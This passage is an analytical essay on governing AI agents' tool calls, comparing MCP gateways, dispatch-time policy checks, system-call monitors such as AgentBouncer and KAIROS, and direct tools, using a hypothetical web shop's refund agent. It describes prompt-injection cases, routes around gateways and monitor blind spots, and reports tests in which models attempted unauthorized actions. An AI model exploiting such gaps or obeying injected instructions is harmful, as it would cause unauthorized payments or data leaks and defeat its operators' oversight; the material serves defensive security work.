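- When the gateway translated an MCP call into an ordinary web request, tool arguments could alter parts of the request that they were not supposed to control.
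- When a request was very long, a rule could examine only its beginning, although the gateway forwarded all of it.
- When a client continued an earlier session, the gateway could apply one server's permissions while sending the call to another server.

The project fixed the translation problem in version 0.12.0 and the other two in version 1.4.0. Another researcher had found the translation problem in four gateways written in different programming languages, so it wasn't limited to one team. The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so the session problem doesn't arise there, but the risks of translation and partial inspection remain.

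Since the fix for long requests, a rule that needs the whole request fails if the gateway can't read all of it. If the rule says what to deny, its failure does not block the request. The project's documentation therefore recommends that administrators write rules that state what to allow or require. An organization that adopts a gateway should test such cases instead of assuming that the gateway will refuse any request it can't fully check.

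### An enforced registry of tools

A gateway needs a list of allowed tools. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* advises customers to keep a registry that records each tool's approved version, permissions, data classification and security review. It warns against keeping the registry as a document that nobody enforces, because agents can then call unapproved tools directly. The system that carries out calls should refuse any tool not on the list.

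AWS sells a gateway for this purpose, but states that it "isn't deny-by-default". Once an administrator adds a tool, any agent that can reach the gateway can use that tool, unless the customer adds separate rules or custom code to decide which agents may call which tools. If the shop put its refund tool behind such a gateway without these restrictions, the agent that drafts marketing copy could send refunds too.

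The registry must also identify tools precisely. Docker's *MCP access policies* recommends that a rule match both a server's name and address. If the rule matched only the name, a developer could register a different server under the approved name. AWS also recommends that customers pin the approved version, so that an agent doesn't pick up a new release before anyone has reviewed it.

AWS also warns that customers who fail to distinguish locally hosted tools from remote MCP servers in a risk assessment may underestimate the risk of the remote servers, which connect the organization to outside systems it does not control. This is a sound reason to review remote servers more strictly. However, gateways tend to leave local tools uncovered, since a gateway can mediate a remote server but not the shop's local refund function. A risk assessment therefore has to record both how far a tool's effects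 extend and whether its calls pass through a mediator.

To find tools outside the registry, AWS recommends automatic checks that compare each agent's configuration with the approved list and report differences. These checks should find an unapproved server in the configuration, but they could easily miss a function written in the agent's code, because nothing requires the developer to declare it anywhere else.

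### Making the gateway the only route

A gateway governs only what agents send through it. Ben Greenberg, in *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, considers a gateway the right place to control MCP tools, but acknowledges that it "can't stop traffic that never goes through it". Security Boulevard's opinion piece *Why MCP Gateways are a Bad Idea (and What to Do Instead)* makes this its first criticism, listing shell commands, software libraries and direct database connections among the things a gateway misses. It adds that partial coverage can be worse than none if it makes people believe they are safe.

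The shop can partly prevent tools from bypassing the gateway by controlling credentials. If the payments key exists only behind the gateway, a refund function in the agent's code can still run, but the payments company will reject its request. The shop doesn't need to find every such function. This is the most useful answer to locally defined tools because it works no matter which framework the developer chose or how they declared the tool.

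Servers behind the gateway must also refuse requests that bypass it. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, found that his own conference demonstration, built with Microsoft's tool for making agents, lacked this protection. Three agents shared one MCP server with eight tools, and each agent had permission to use only some of them, but only the agents' side enforced these permissions. The server had no authentication, so it would have answered any caller who knew its address.

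Controlling credentials doesn't restrict tools that need none, such as a function that sends text to a public website. An organization needs network rules for these. One simple example is Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway*, a proxy that refuses connections to any host not on its list. Magpie's tools use the proxy because their settings direct them to it. A program that ignored those settings could connect directly, unless the machine or network also blocked direct connections.

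The changes at the shop would look roughly like this:

| Tool | How the shop could route it through the gateway | What the gateway would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | It already goes through the gateway | Direct calls, unless the orders server refuses them |
| `issue_refund` | Move the function and the payments key to a server behind the gateway | Attempts by a local copy, which would fail without the key |
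| `create_return_label` | Connect the courier's API to the gateway and remove the key from the agent | Attempts by a local copy, which would fail without the key |
| `web_search` | Switch off the hosted tool and offer a search server instead | Searches by any agent whose developer switches the hosted tool back on |
| `shell` | Run it in a sealed-off environment with no keys and no network access except to the gateway | Commands that read or change files inside that environment |

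The hosted search is especially hard to control with network rules because the agent must reach its model provider to work, and the provider offers hosted tools through the same connection. InfoQ (2026) reports a related failure in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. Its network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's address, and a malicious file caused the agent to upload a user's files through that address to an attacker's account. Anthropic responded with a proxy that accepts only the credential issued for that session. Allowing an address allows everything a program can do there, so the shop would also need to inspect or restrict its requests to the model provider.

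Even where the shop makes a local tool's calls fail, the gateway can't keep the tool's definition out of the model's input.

Closing the other routes also limits what an agent can do. simedw (2026), in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, notes that agents use the internet to read documentation, copy public code and search for information. Someone has to build and maintain an exception or a replacement behind the gateway for each of these uses.

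The gateway also becomes a more attractive target. Security Boulevard objects that it collects passwords and keys in one more place. Snap's design partly addresses this. For servers behind the gateway, Snap keeps the credentials for outside services in a separate system that its security team owns, so neither the gateway nor the MCP servers store them. The credentials are still concentrated in one system, but Snap already had that system. The shop's present arrangement is hardly safer, because the payments key sits beside the agent and a shell that may be able to read it.

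An outage would affect every agent that depends on the gateway. Son's design refuses all tool calls if its language model is unavailable, which is secure but stops all work that needs tools. An operator who lets calls through during an outage keeps the agents running but loses control of them meanwhile. For the shop, it may make sense to let order lookups continue but hold refunds until the gateway recovers.

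The work that is hardest to estimate is blocking routes around the gateway everywhere agents run. They run on laptops, test servers and cloud services, and each place needs its own network rules. A company can instead divert web traffic to a gateway without changing the agents' settings, but Gaikwad notes that the gateway must then decrypt the traffic to read the calls, and every agent must trust the gateway's certificate. This method doesn't reach servers that communicate over stdio or run inside the agent's process. Anthropic's engineers have put more effort into access boundaries, such as sandboxes and network controls, than into other ways of limiting damage by agents, but the company reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened at those boundaries.

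### Counting the paths

A company that has tried to close the other routes still has to check whether it succeeded, because even a careful designer can easily be wrong. Son claimed full mediation and later withdrew the claim. For the revised paper, he built a test program that listed the 59 paths from agents to the system and recorded how the system checked each one.

| Type of path | Total | Checked by the gateway | Needs no check | Unchecked and able to reach resources |
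|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls available to other programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths in the "needs no check" column only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The gateway checked 43 of the 49 paths that do need a check, or 88%. Son names the six it didn't check and plans to close those gaps.

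All six gaps were outside MCP. If Son had counted only MCP tools, he would have found that the gateway checked 20 out of 20, which would have been accurate but misleading. A company that measures its gateway by the number of MCP servers connected to it also overlooks the tools outside MCP.

A percentage can also hide what matters most, since the one tool the shop's gateway originally covered could only read orders. A useful count would start from actions that could do harm, such as sending a refund, and list every credential and connection that allows each one. The shop would have to gather this from the agents' code, their configuration and the records of the services they use, because the gateway logs only the calls that reach it.

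## The case for checking actions in the framework or the operating system

The gateway can't block a refund request it never receives. The shop could solve this by moving its refund function behind the gateway, or it could leave the function where it is and attach the check to the action itself. The same rule would then apply whether the developer wrote the refund tool as a local function, generated it from an API description or connected an MCP server.

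The framework could run such a check when it dispatches a tool call. The operating system could also run it, because any program must go through the operating system to open a file or contact another machine.

### What frameworks check at dispatch

At dispatch, the framework has the tool's name and exact arguments, and the tool has not yet run, so the framework can still check the call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three projects to find out whether, by default, a fixed rule checks the argument values before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check fails. The projects were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, the agent framework LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library that connects agents to the payments company Stripe. He recorded the exact version of each so that others can repeat the audit.

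None of the three frameworks had such a rule. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool's name, usually check the format of the arguments, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, functions the framework runs when certain events occur, but the value a callback returns does not stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with the requested name exists and then passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex sends the model a "not found" message but doesn't raise a security alert.

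Developers can limit an agent that uses Stripe's toolkit by choosing which actions it has and by using a Stripe key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies. Stripe also runs a remote MCP server, which may have further checks that Mellafe Zuvic could not inspect.

All three projects therefore provide capability gating and leave per-call authorization to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic compares an agent built this way to a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, text in a customer's message could lead the model to request a refund on someone else's order. The framework would run the function, which would use the shop's own payments key.

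Mellafe Zuvic's finding concerns the frameworks' default settings, and he doesn't claim to have found a software vulnerability. Developers can add human approval to both LangChain and LlamaIndex, but the defaults still matter because models do attempt unauthorized actions. In a companion test of 27 models, he planted instructions that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. These were attempts in a sealed-off test environment, so the rates measure how often a check would be needed, not how often real agents cause losses.

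### One refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a check called ScopeGate, which applies fixed rules and uses no language model. The operator writes the rules and stores them where the model cannot change them. Otherwise, injected text that can change a call could also change the rule for that call.

Suppose the shop adopts ScopeGate for `issue_refund`. When a conversation starts, the shop's software loads the signed-in customer's order numbers from the database as the allowed values for `order_id`. The policy caps the refund at 5,000 cents and requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request. The model then requests a refund of 4,000 cents on order A-10442.

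1. ScopeGate looks for `issue_refund` in its policy and finds it. It would refuse any tool missing from the policy, including one that the developer added yesterday.
2. It checks the arguments that have a list of allowed values. A-10442 is one of this customer's orders, so the call continues. Another customer's order number would end it here.
3. It checks that the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The 4,000 cents pass, but a request for 4,000 euros, or 400,000 cents, would not.
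4. It checks that the shop's software has supplied an idempotency key for this refund. A key made up by the model wouldn't count.
5. It allows the call because every check succeeded. Denial is the default, so an error at any stage also leads to a refusal.

The refund function runs only after that. The third stage shows that even a short rule is easy to get wrong. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts above the ceiling, but it let through "not a number", a special computer value that is neither above nor below any limit. A test exposed the mistake, and the rule now requires the amount to be within the permitted range.

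The procedure still permits some wrong refunds. Its ceiling applies to the tool, not to each order, so the model could refund 50 euros on a lamp that cost 40. The shop would need another rule that looks up the price. The fourth stage checks that a key is present, but the payment service has to recognize a repeated key and ignore the second request. If the shop's software issued a new key for every call, twenty refunds of 40 euros would all pass.

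Mellafe Zuvic tested the effect of the check with a single call that would redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's ordinary dispatch carried out the call against a simulated payments system. With ScopeGate in front, the second stage refused the same call and the tool never ran.

Across all the tests, ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 prepared attacks and none of the 29 unauthorized attempts by a language model that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt. It refused none of the 10 harmless calls.

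These totals are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. One author designed the check and ran the tests, all the payments were simulated, and the samples are small. If ScopeGate wrongly refused one harmless call in five, a test of ten harmless calls would still show no refusals about 11% of the time. The paired test is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a check at dispatch can stop a call to a local function that the framework would otherwise run.

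### One set of rules for several frameworks

Without a gateway, a company might have to rewrite its checks for each framework. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents open-source software that reduces this duplication. A shared policy engine evaluates each action before it runs, and an adapter connects the engine to each framework using features such as callbacks in LangChain, plugins in Google's Agent Development Kit or middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* defines the interface that every adapter must follow. The shop could write its refund rule once and use it for agents on several frameworks.

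Microsoft states that the toolkit's rules apply equally to MCP, function calls, web APIs and messages between agents. One policy could therefore cover the order lookup, the local refund function and the courier's API, although only the order lookup goes through the shop's gateway. Because the engine evaluates fixed rules, it is far faster than the language model in Son's gateway. Microsoft reports that it makes nearly all decisions in less than 0.1 milliseconds.

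For tools that do use MCP, the toolkit can also examine their definitions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, requires a scanner to look for hidden text and suspicious instructions in a tool's description. The scanner also stores a hash of the description and schema so it can report later changes.

In an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts, Microsoft compared its approach with writing the rules into the agent's prompt. The prompt-only agent broke the rules in more than a quarter of cases. Microsoft stands to benefit from this result, but the weakness affects any agent whose only safeguard is its prompt.

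Adopters still need to test whether a refusal stops the call in their own framework. Microsoft's LangChain adapter uses callbacks, and Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value cannot stop a call. An adapter might still block the call by raising an error or wrapping the tool. But an adapter that relied only on the return value would record a refusal while the refund still went out.

The toolkit also evaluates each call separately. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post messages to Slack. The agent could post the whole customer list in a public channel, and both calls would comply with the policy. The developer can limit the total number of calls, but a limit low enough to prevent twenty refunds might also interrupt a long, legitimate task. Microsoft says it is working on rules for whole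 sequences of calls.

Dispatch is also a convenient place to keep records. The NorthCUA Team's *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a framework for agents that operate desktop and web software. The framework records calls to local functions and MCP tools in the same interaction history and through the same recording services. Each recorded action stays linked to the user's request and its session.

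In the shop, a record like this would link the 40-euro refund to the order lookup and the customer's message, which the payments company's log doesn't do. The NorthCUA team built the recorder mainly to collect training material, and the developers run it themselves. The recorder shows that a framework can record calls to local and MCP tools together, but a security team would also need to control the records, or at least receive copies that the developers can't alter.

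### Checks that the developer has to install

A rule at dispatch works only if someone connects it to the agent, and that person is normally the developer the rule is meant to restrain. In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to OpenAI's AgentKit, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. They call the controls in these products "developer-dependent" because the developer must place or program each one correctly, and they say much the same of LangGraph. Their paper promotes a rival design, but OpenAI's guardrails, which cover only some kinds of tools, support their description.

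Microsoft's documentation also supports this case. If a developer installs the toolkit but loads no policies, the toolkit allows every action, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Similarly, an empty list of allowed tools in the toolkit's MCP gateway permits every tool that no other rule blocks. Both the policy check and the gateway are designed to refuse calls when a check produces an error, but a missing policy doesn't count as an error. An auditor who only confirms that the toolkit is installed could therefore approve an agent with no working restrictions.

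Microsoft acknowledges that "optional security tends to go unadopted", so its toolkit puts the check in the path that every action takes. That helps once the toolkit is running, but a developer still has to install it and add a few lines of configuration to each agent. Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, which uses a portable file to set where in the agent's loop the checks take place. A security team could write and review this file centrally, but each agent would still have to load it.

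A company can make this less dependent on individual developers. It can supply a version of the framework with the checks already connected and use the toolkit's strict mode, which denies anything the policy doesn't explicitly allow. Before each release, it can also attempt a forbidden call to confirm that the call is blocked. If the security team controls both the framework version and the policy, a developer can't disable the check by editing the agent's code.

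Even then, Son's objection to safety libraries applies, because the checks run inside the agent's process. Microsoft describes its toolkit as middleware and recommends adding containers and network rules, which work outside the application. The framework's other controls may also be less reliable than their names suggest. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found gaps in the stop and approval functions of all six.

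A check at dispatch also examines only the tool's name and arguments. If the shop's `shell` tool receives the command `python cleanup.py`, the check can examine that command but not everything the script will do. A tool with a harmless name can likewise contain harmful code. Catching such code requires checking what it does when it runs.

### Checking system calls

Programs act on files, networks and other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel, 2026) is a system that intercepts these requests while an agent's tool is running. The kernel holds each request until AgentBouncer allows or refuses it, whether the request came from an MCP tool, a local function or a script the agent has just written.

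Even a simple command produces many system calls, so AgentBouncer uses the quickest source of a decision first:

1. It reuses its earlier decision if the language model described below has already ruled on the same request during this task.
2. Otherwise, it consults a fixed list of 60 general permissions, which cover such things as running standard system programs.
3. Next, it checks whether an earlier decision covers the whole folder or group of web addresses that contains the requested item.
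4. If none of these applies, it asks a language model.

The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the specific request. It assesses whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse unsafe requests however useful they seem, and the less clearly a request is needed, the more certain its safety must be. In tests without attacks, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task and needed the model for about eight of them.

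In one test, a tool called `validate_patch` is described as checking the format of a proposed code change. It does that, but it also tries to delete a system file that holds group passwords. The call looks harmless at dispatch. AgentBouncer lets the tool read the code change and blocks only the deletion. The tool receives an ordinary "permission denied" error, and the agent can finish its work.

Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks, pursuing each of 85 harmful goals in four ways: adding instructions to the task, supplying a malicious tool, leaving a harmful script on the machine, and hiding code in the project the agent was working on. The legitimate tasks were real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test set. They compared AgentBouncer with other defenses, some of which check tool calls while others check what happens on the machine.

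| Defense | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Malicious-tool attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 100.0% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan for the task | 83.5% | 100.0% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a safety model | 11.5% | 12.9% | 1.2% |
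| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 50.6% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 7.1% | 72.9% |

The malicious-tool column matters most for choosing whether to check actions at dispatch or in the operating system. AgentSpec and Drift stopped almost none of these attacks, because the harmful step never appeared in the tool call. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped most of them, but it refused so many harmless calls that the agent could hardly work. AgentSentinel could detect harmful events but sometimes ended the program only after the damage was done. The researchers had to adapt AgentSpec and Drift to their test agent, so the exact differences in results are less certain than the reason for them.

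An agent protected by AgentBouncer solved about as many tasks as an unprotected one, and AgentBouncer's refusals caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds. A programmer who leaves an agent to fix a bug may not mind the delay, but a customer waiting in a chat probably would.

In most of the 36 attacks that succeeded, the agent took a step that wasn't clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Other successful attacks added text to a file that runs when a user opens a shell. AgentBouncer's model had information about which file the tool would change but not what text it would add, and the same kind of change can be legitimate.

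When Joos and Pradel removed the language model and refused everything outside the 60 permissions, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. Programming agents need access to files and programs that nobody can list in advance. The shop's agent has a much narrower job, so a fixed list of permitted files and addresses might suit it. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for predictable work, though they did not test an agent of this kind.

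In the tests, the tools ran in a supervised container separate from both the agent and AgentBouncer. The shop's refund function runs inside the agent's own process, so the shop would also have to move it into such a container or extend supervision to the agent itself. Part of the integration still depends on whoever builds the agent, because the framework has to give the language model context by notifying AgentBouncer when each tool call starts.

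### Holding effects until more is known

AgentBouncer has to decide on a request before the agent can continue, but evidence that a step is harmful may appear only later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can postpone the decision. The whole agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a monitor outside the virtual machine handles file changes in the agent's working folder and all network requests. The agent needs no modification, so the method can also work with closed-source agents.

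The operator's policy states which sources are trustworthy, which data is sensitive and which destinations may receive it. When the agent tries to produce an effect outside the virtual machine, the monitor applies the policy as follows:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. If not, the monitor checks whether the values that determine the effect, such as a recipient or a web address, came from a trusted source.
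3. It then checks whether any sensitive data in the effect may go to that destination.
4. If the effect passes both checks, the monitor releases it. Otherwise, it defers the decision.

The monitor makes a deferred file change in a temporary copy of the folder, so the agent can use the changed file while the original stays the same. It holds a web request that would change something, such as a payment, and gives the agent a stand-in reply. A request for information usually needs a real reply, so the monitor decides whether to allow it before sending it. A language model, called the oracle, later examines the deferred effects and the events around them and releases or refuses each one, though a person could do this instead.

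Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent that follows an online guide to prepare a software project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt normal work. Instead, the monitor holds the change while the agent continues. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. The policy refuses this, and the oracle then has good reason to discard the hook as well.

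The main tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with 629 attack cases. Other tests used AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo, in which an attacker rewrites failed attacks over six rounds.

| Test set and agent's model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, KAIROS | Harmless tasks completed, no defense | Harmless tasks completed, KAIROS |
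|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The undefended results for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the publishers of those test sets. On AgentDojo, the researchers also tried a strict version that refused every effect the policy couldn't approve by itself. It stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. Deferral and the oracle therefore doubled the number of harmless tasks completed, with no measurable loss of security.

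Holding effects causes problems when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with KAIROS and 55.5% without a defense. The shop's agent could have the same problem with a refund. It needs the refund number from the payments company to answer the customer, and a stand-in reply doesn't contain a real one. If the oracle later rejects the refund, the monitor notifies the agent but can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context.

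These results are better evidence for the decision method than for the placement of the monitor. The test sets simulate their tools inside a program, so no real file changes or web requests crossed the virtual machine's boundary. Hempel and colleagues instead connected the monitor to the simulated tool calls through an adapter. Their test policy specified, for each tool, which argument contained the destination and whether the action was reversible. A monitor at the real boundary receives no tool names or labelled arguments, so it would have to defer some decisions that the tested version could make itself.

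The researchers found that the real boundary added about two milliseconds to each file operation or web request. They have not shown that the complete system, deployed at that boundary, would stop the same share of attacks.

### What the operating system can't tell about a refund

Even if the refund function runs where AgentBouncer or KAIROS can check it, the system call it makes to contact the payments company contains only a network address and a port number. The encrypted connection hides the amount, so the system call for a correct refund could be identical to the one for a refund of 4,000 euros.

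Both systems therefore send network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The proxy can read the amount and the payment reference, but these don't show whether the shop owes the customer any money. AgentBouncer's language model also receives the task and the tool call, so it might detect an implausible amount. It would need the shop's records to confirm that the refund is due.

KAIROS can check whether a value came from a trusted source, but only if the two values are identical apart from capitalization and spacing. If the trusted order record gives the price as "40.00" and the refund request contains "4000" cents, the two don't match. If the shop's policy requires a trusted amount, the monitor would then defer a correct refund to the oracle. A fraudulent refund of 4,000 cents on a different order might match some other trusted value and pass that part of the check.

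A rule at dispatch has the opposite strengths. It receives the order number and amount under their proper names, and the shop can give it access to prices and earlier refunds. However, it can't tell whether the function will do what its name suggests. The two kinds of check would cover the shop's five tools differently:

| Tool | What a check at dispatch can examine | What a system-call monitor with a decrypting proxy can examine |
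|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | The order number | The request to the gateway |
| `issue_refund` | The order number and amount, but not what the function's code does | The request to the payments company, if the function runs in the supervised environment |
| `create_return_label` | The operation and its arguments | The request to the courier, on the same condition |
| `web_search` | Nothing, because the framework doesn't dispatch the call | Nothing in AgentBouncer's tested set-up; KAIROS can log the agent's traffic with the model provider but lets it through |
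| `shell` | The text of the command | The files, programs and network connections that the command uses |

The shop could use both, with a refund rule at dispatch and a monitor around the shell, but it would still need another control for the hosted search. Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the model provider as part of the agent. Their monitor decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through.

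The same connection carries the tool definitions to the model. The KAIROS log could help the security team learn later which definitions the agent sent, but the monitor doesn't remove any of them. AgentBouncer gives a tool's description to its own language model as context and leaves the agent's copy unchanged. If the courier rewrote the description of `create_return_label` overnight, the shop's agent would read the new text the next morning under either system. Both systems could act only on the files and requests that followed.

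## The case for direct tools, and which route agents take when both are open

If the shop's developer had written `create_return_label` by hand instead of generating it from the courier's document, nobody at the courier could change the text the model reads. The definition would be in the shop's repository beside the code it describes, and a colleague could review every change to either before release.

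Many experienced developers prefer to give agents direct tools, which are either functions in the agent's own code or command-line programs that the agent runs through a shell. They think an MCP server often adds components and text that the agent doesn't need.

### Small tools under the developer's control

In *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, Zechner (2025) describes replacing a large MCP server for controlling a browser with a few short scripts that start the browser, open a page, run code in it and take a screenshot. The agent reads about the scripts in a text file that adds 225 tokens, or word fragments, to its input. Two popular MCP servers for the same job use about 13,700 and 18,000 tokens because they offer 21 and 26 tools, respectively, to suit many kinds of user.

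Scripts are also easy to combine and change. An agent can save one script's output to a file and pass it to another program, whereas the result of an MCP call normally goes back through the model's input. When Zechner needed a tool to read a website's cookies, his agent wrote one in under a minute. To add it to someone else's MCP server, he would first have had to understand the server's code.

Fewer components also leave fewer places where a fault can go unnoticed. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) encountered such a fault while comparing MCP with command-line tools for *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. They had written an MCP server's credential in a form that one agent program didn't recognize. The server started, and the agent received its tool definitions and called the tools, but GitHub rejected every call. The run's cost and tool calls looked normal,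 and only the agent's closing message revealed the cause.

A command-line program can also use an existing account. GitHub's `gh`, for example, uses the login of whoever runs it, so GitHub's own permissions apply and nobody has to maintain a second set.

Direct access can also let an agent do more. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Depending on the model, agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, compared with 33% to 39% for agents with published MCP servers. In a task to order an iPad, the MCP agent found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. The terminal agent tried several wrong addresses before it found one that worked.

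Bechard and colleagues attribute this gap to the servers' tools, not to MCP itself. The server for ServiceNow, their employer, offered 83 narrow tools, and agents using it completed fewer than a fifth of their tasks. Agents completed more than half of their tasks with another platform's server, which offered seven general-purpose tools.

### When direct tools save text

The saving in text is largest for well-known command-line programs such as `git`, which models saw so often in training that they need little explanation of them. chrlschn (2026), in *mcp is dead long live mcp*, accepts this saving but notes that a company's own web API still needs explaining. The shop's refund service would also need explaining. A function in the agent's code saves no text merely by being local, because the model still receives its definition.

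MCP's supporters point to tool search, which loads definitions on demand. On Hacker News, a discussion site, a commenter called dend, who claims to be one of MCP's core maintainers, says tool search has made the complaint about how much text definitions take up out of date. A commenter who favors command-line tools replies that tool search helps only in programs that support it, while an agent can run a command-line program with `--help` anywhere. Ronacher (2025), in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*, adds that server owners have begun trimming their definitions to save text, which can leave too little to explain how a tool works.

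In an earlier essay, *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) reports that agents using command-line tools often fail at first with unfamiliar syntax and lose track of programs that stay open across several commands. His remedy is an MCP server with a single tool that runs any Python code. In one test, an agent used it to debug a program in about 45 seconds and seven calls. The agent then wrote the steps into a script, which repeated the work with one call in under five seconds.

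Such a server complies with a rule that every tool must use MCP, and a gateway could log the code sent to it. But a list of approved tools would barely restrict the agent, because the one approved tool can do almost anything.

### Static and dynamic integration

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, argue that MCP replaced static integrations controlled by developers with dynamic ones driven by users. Previously, an engineer read an API's documentation, reviewed its security and wrote a connector with suitable checks. With MCP, an end user can connect an agent to a server without an engineer, and the agent works out how to use it.

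A review of a dynamic integration can quickly go out of date. Errico and colleagues report that almost all hosts automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. If the owner of a code-hosting server added a `delete_repository` tool, connected agents would gain it without anyone's approval. Existing tools can also change. In September 2025, a new version of an unofficial server for Postmark, an email service, began secretly copying every email to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week, and users who always ran the latest version received the change without noticing.

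Well-meant changes to a server can also cause trouble. Ronacher had written notes to help his agent use the MCP server of Sentry, an error-tracking service. Sentry then switched the server's queries to plain language, which made his notes a hindrance, and he didn't notice right away.

Some developers see this freedom to change as MCP's main advantage. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Steve Krouse, who describes an ordinary API as a promise to the developers whose code depends on it. A model reads an MCP server's definitions again each time, so the owner can change them constantly without breaking that promise. This speeds up development, but a security team that approved a server can't assume that the approval still fits a few months later.

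A reviewed local tool can therefore be safer than a protocol tool that someone else can change remotely. If the shop keeps its refund function in its own repository and pins its library versions, the code stays the same until someone at the shop edits it. But reviewing the code doesn't show when the model will call the function. Errico and colleagues note that nobody can determine in advance exactly which tools an agent will use, or in what order.

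A tool's location is also only a rough guide to whether it can change. The developer attached the shop's courier tool directly, but the tool is dynamic because the agent reloads the courier's document at every start. An MCP server that the shop runs itself at a fixed version is static.

Errico and colleagues therefore recommend a gateway with a private registry, fixed versions and a new review of each update, rather than a return to hand-written connectors. Ngiam works at MintMCP, whose business is MCP, but a fixed version would have protected Postmark users from the malicious update.

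### Who reviews a tool and whose account it uses

The safety of a local tool depends on someone reviewing it, and the developers who argue for direct tools describe little review. Ronacher has his agent write and maintain its own tools, and admits that the one for Sentry is "probably quite buggy". Zechner runs his agent with permission prompts turned off. His browser script can copy his profile, including cookies and logins, so an agent using it could act on any site where he is signed in. Zechner takes these risks on his own machine, but if the shop worked this way, its customers would share them.

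A company would normally have a colleague review the code, but the review isn't independent control if that colleague belongs to the team that builds the agent. Both people want the feature to work, and either could approve a refund function that has no limit. The shop could require the payments team to approve any change to the files that contain its tools. Even without a gateway, this would give someone other than the agent's developer a say over definitions and code, but it wouldn't control individual calls.

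Existing account permissions have a similar weakness, since a developer's `gh` login may give an agent access to every repository the developer can reach, even though the agent needs only one. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts command-line tools, which grant their full capability by default, with MCP connectors, which offer only declared operations.

In practice, the difference can be small. Errico and colleagues counted more than 90 tools on GitHub's official MCP server, including ones that delete files and logs. A command-line program with a restricted key may be able to do less, but creating that key is an extra step for the developer.

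A shared command-line login, like the shop's payments key, also makes it harder to tell who did what. Errico and colleagues describe the same problem in MCP servers where a whole organization shares one key, so moving a tool to MCP doesn't solve it unless each user or agent gets its own identity.

MCP does make it easier to keep credentials away from the agent. Willison (2026) quotes Sean Lynch, who considers this its real advantage over command-line tools. The login can happen outside the model's input, and possibly outside the agent's software. Lynch suggests that an ideal MCP might be just an authentication gateway.

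The freedom that helped the terminal agents in Bechard and colleagues' study also makes agents harder to govern. An agent that can try any address until one works can also find an operation nobody meant it to have. Errico and colleagues make a similar criticism of an official MCP server for databases, which has a tool that accepts any query. They would replace that tool with narrow ones for approved queries, such as one that returns the revenue for a given month. Narrow tools are easier to control, but they are also the reason the MCP agent could not order the iPad.

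### The MCP maintainers' replies

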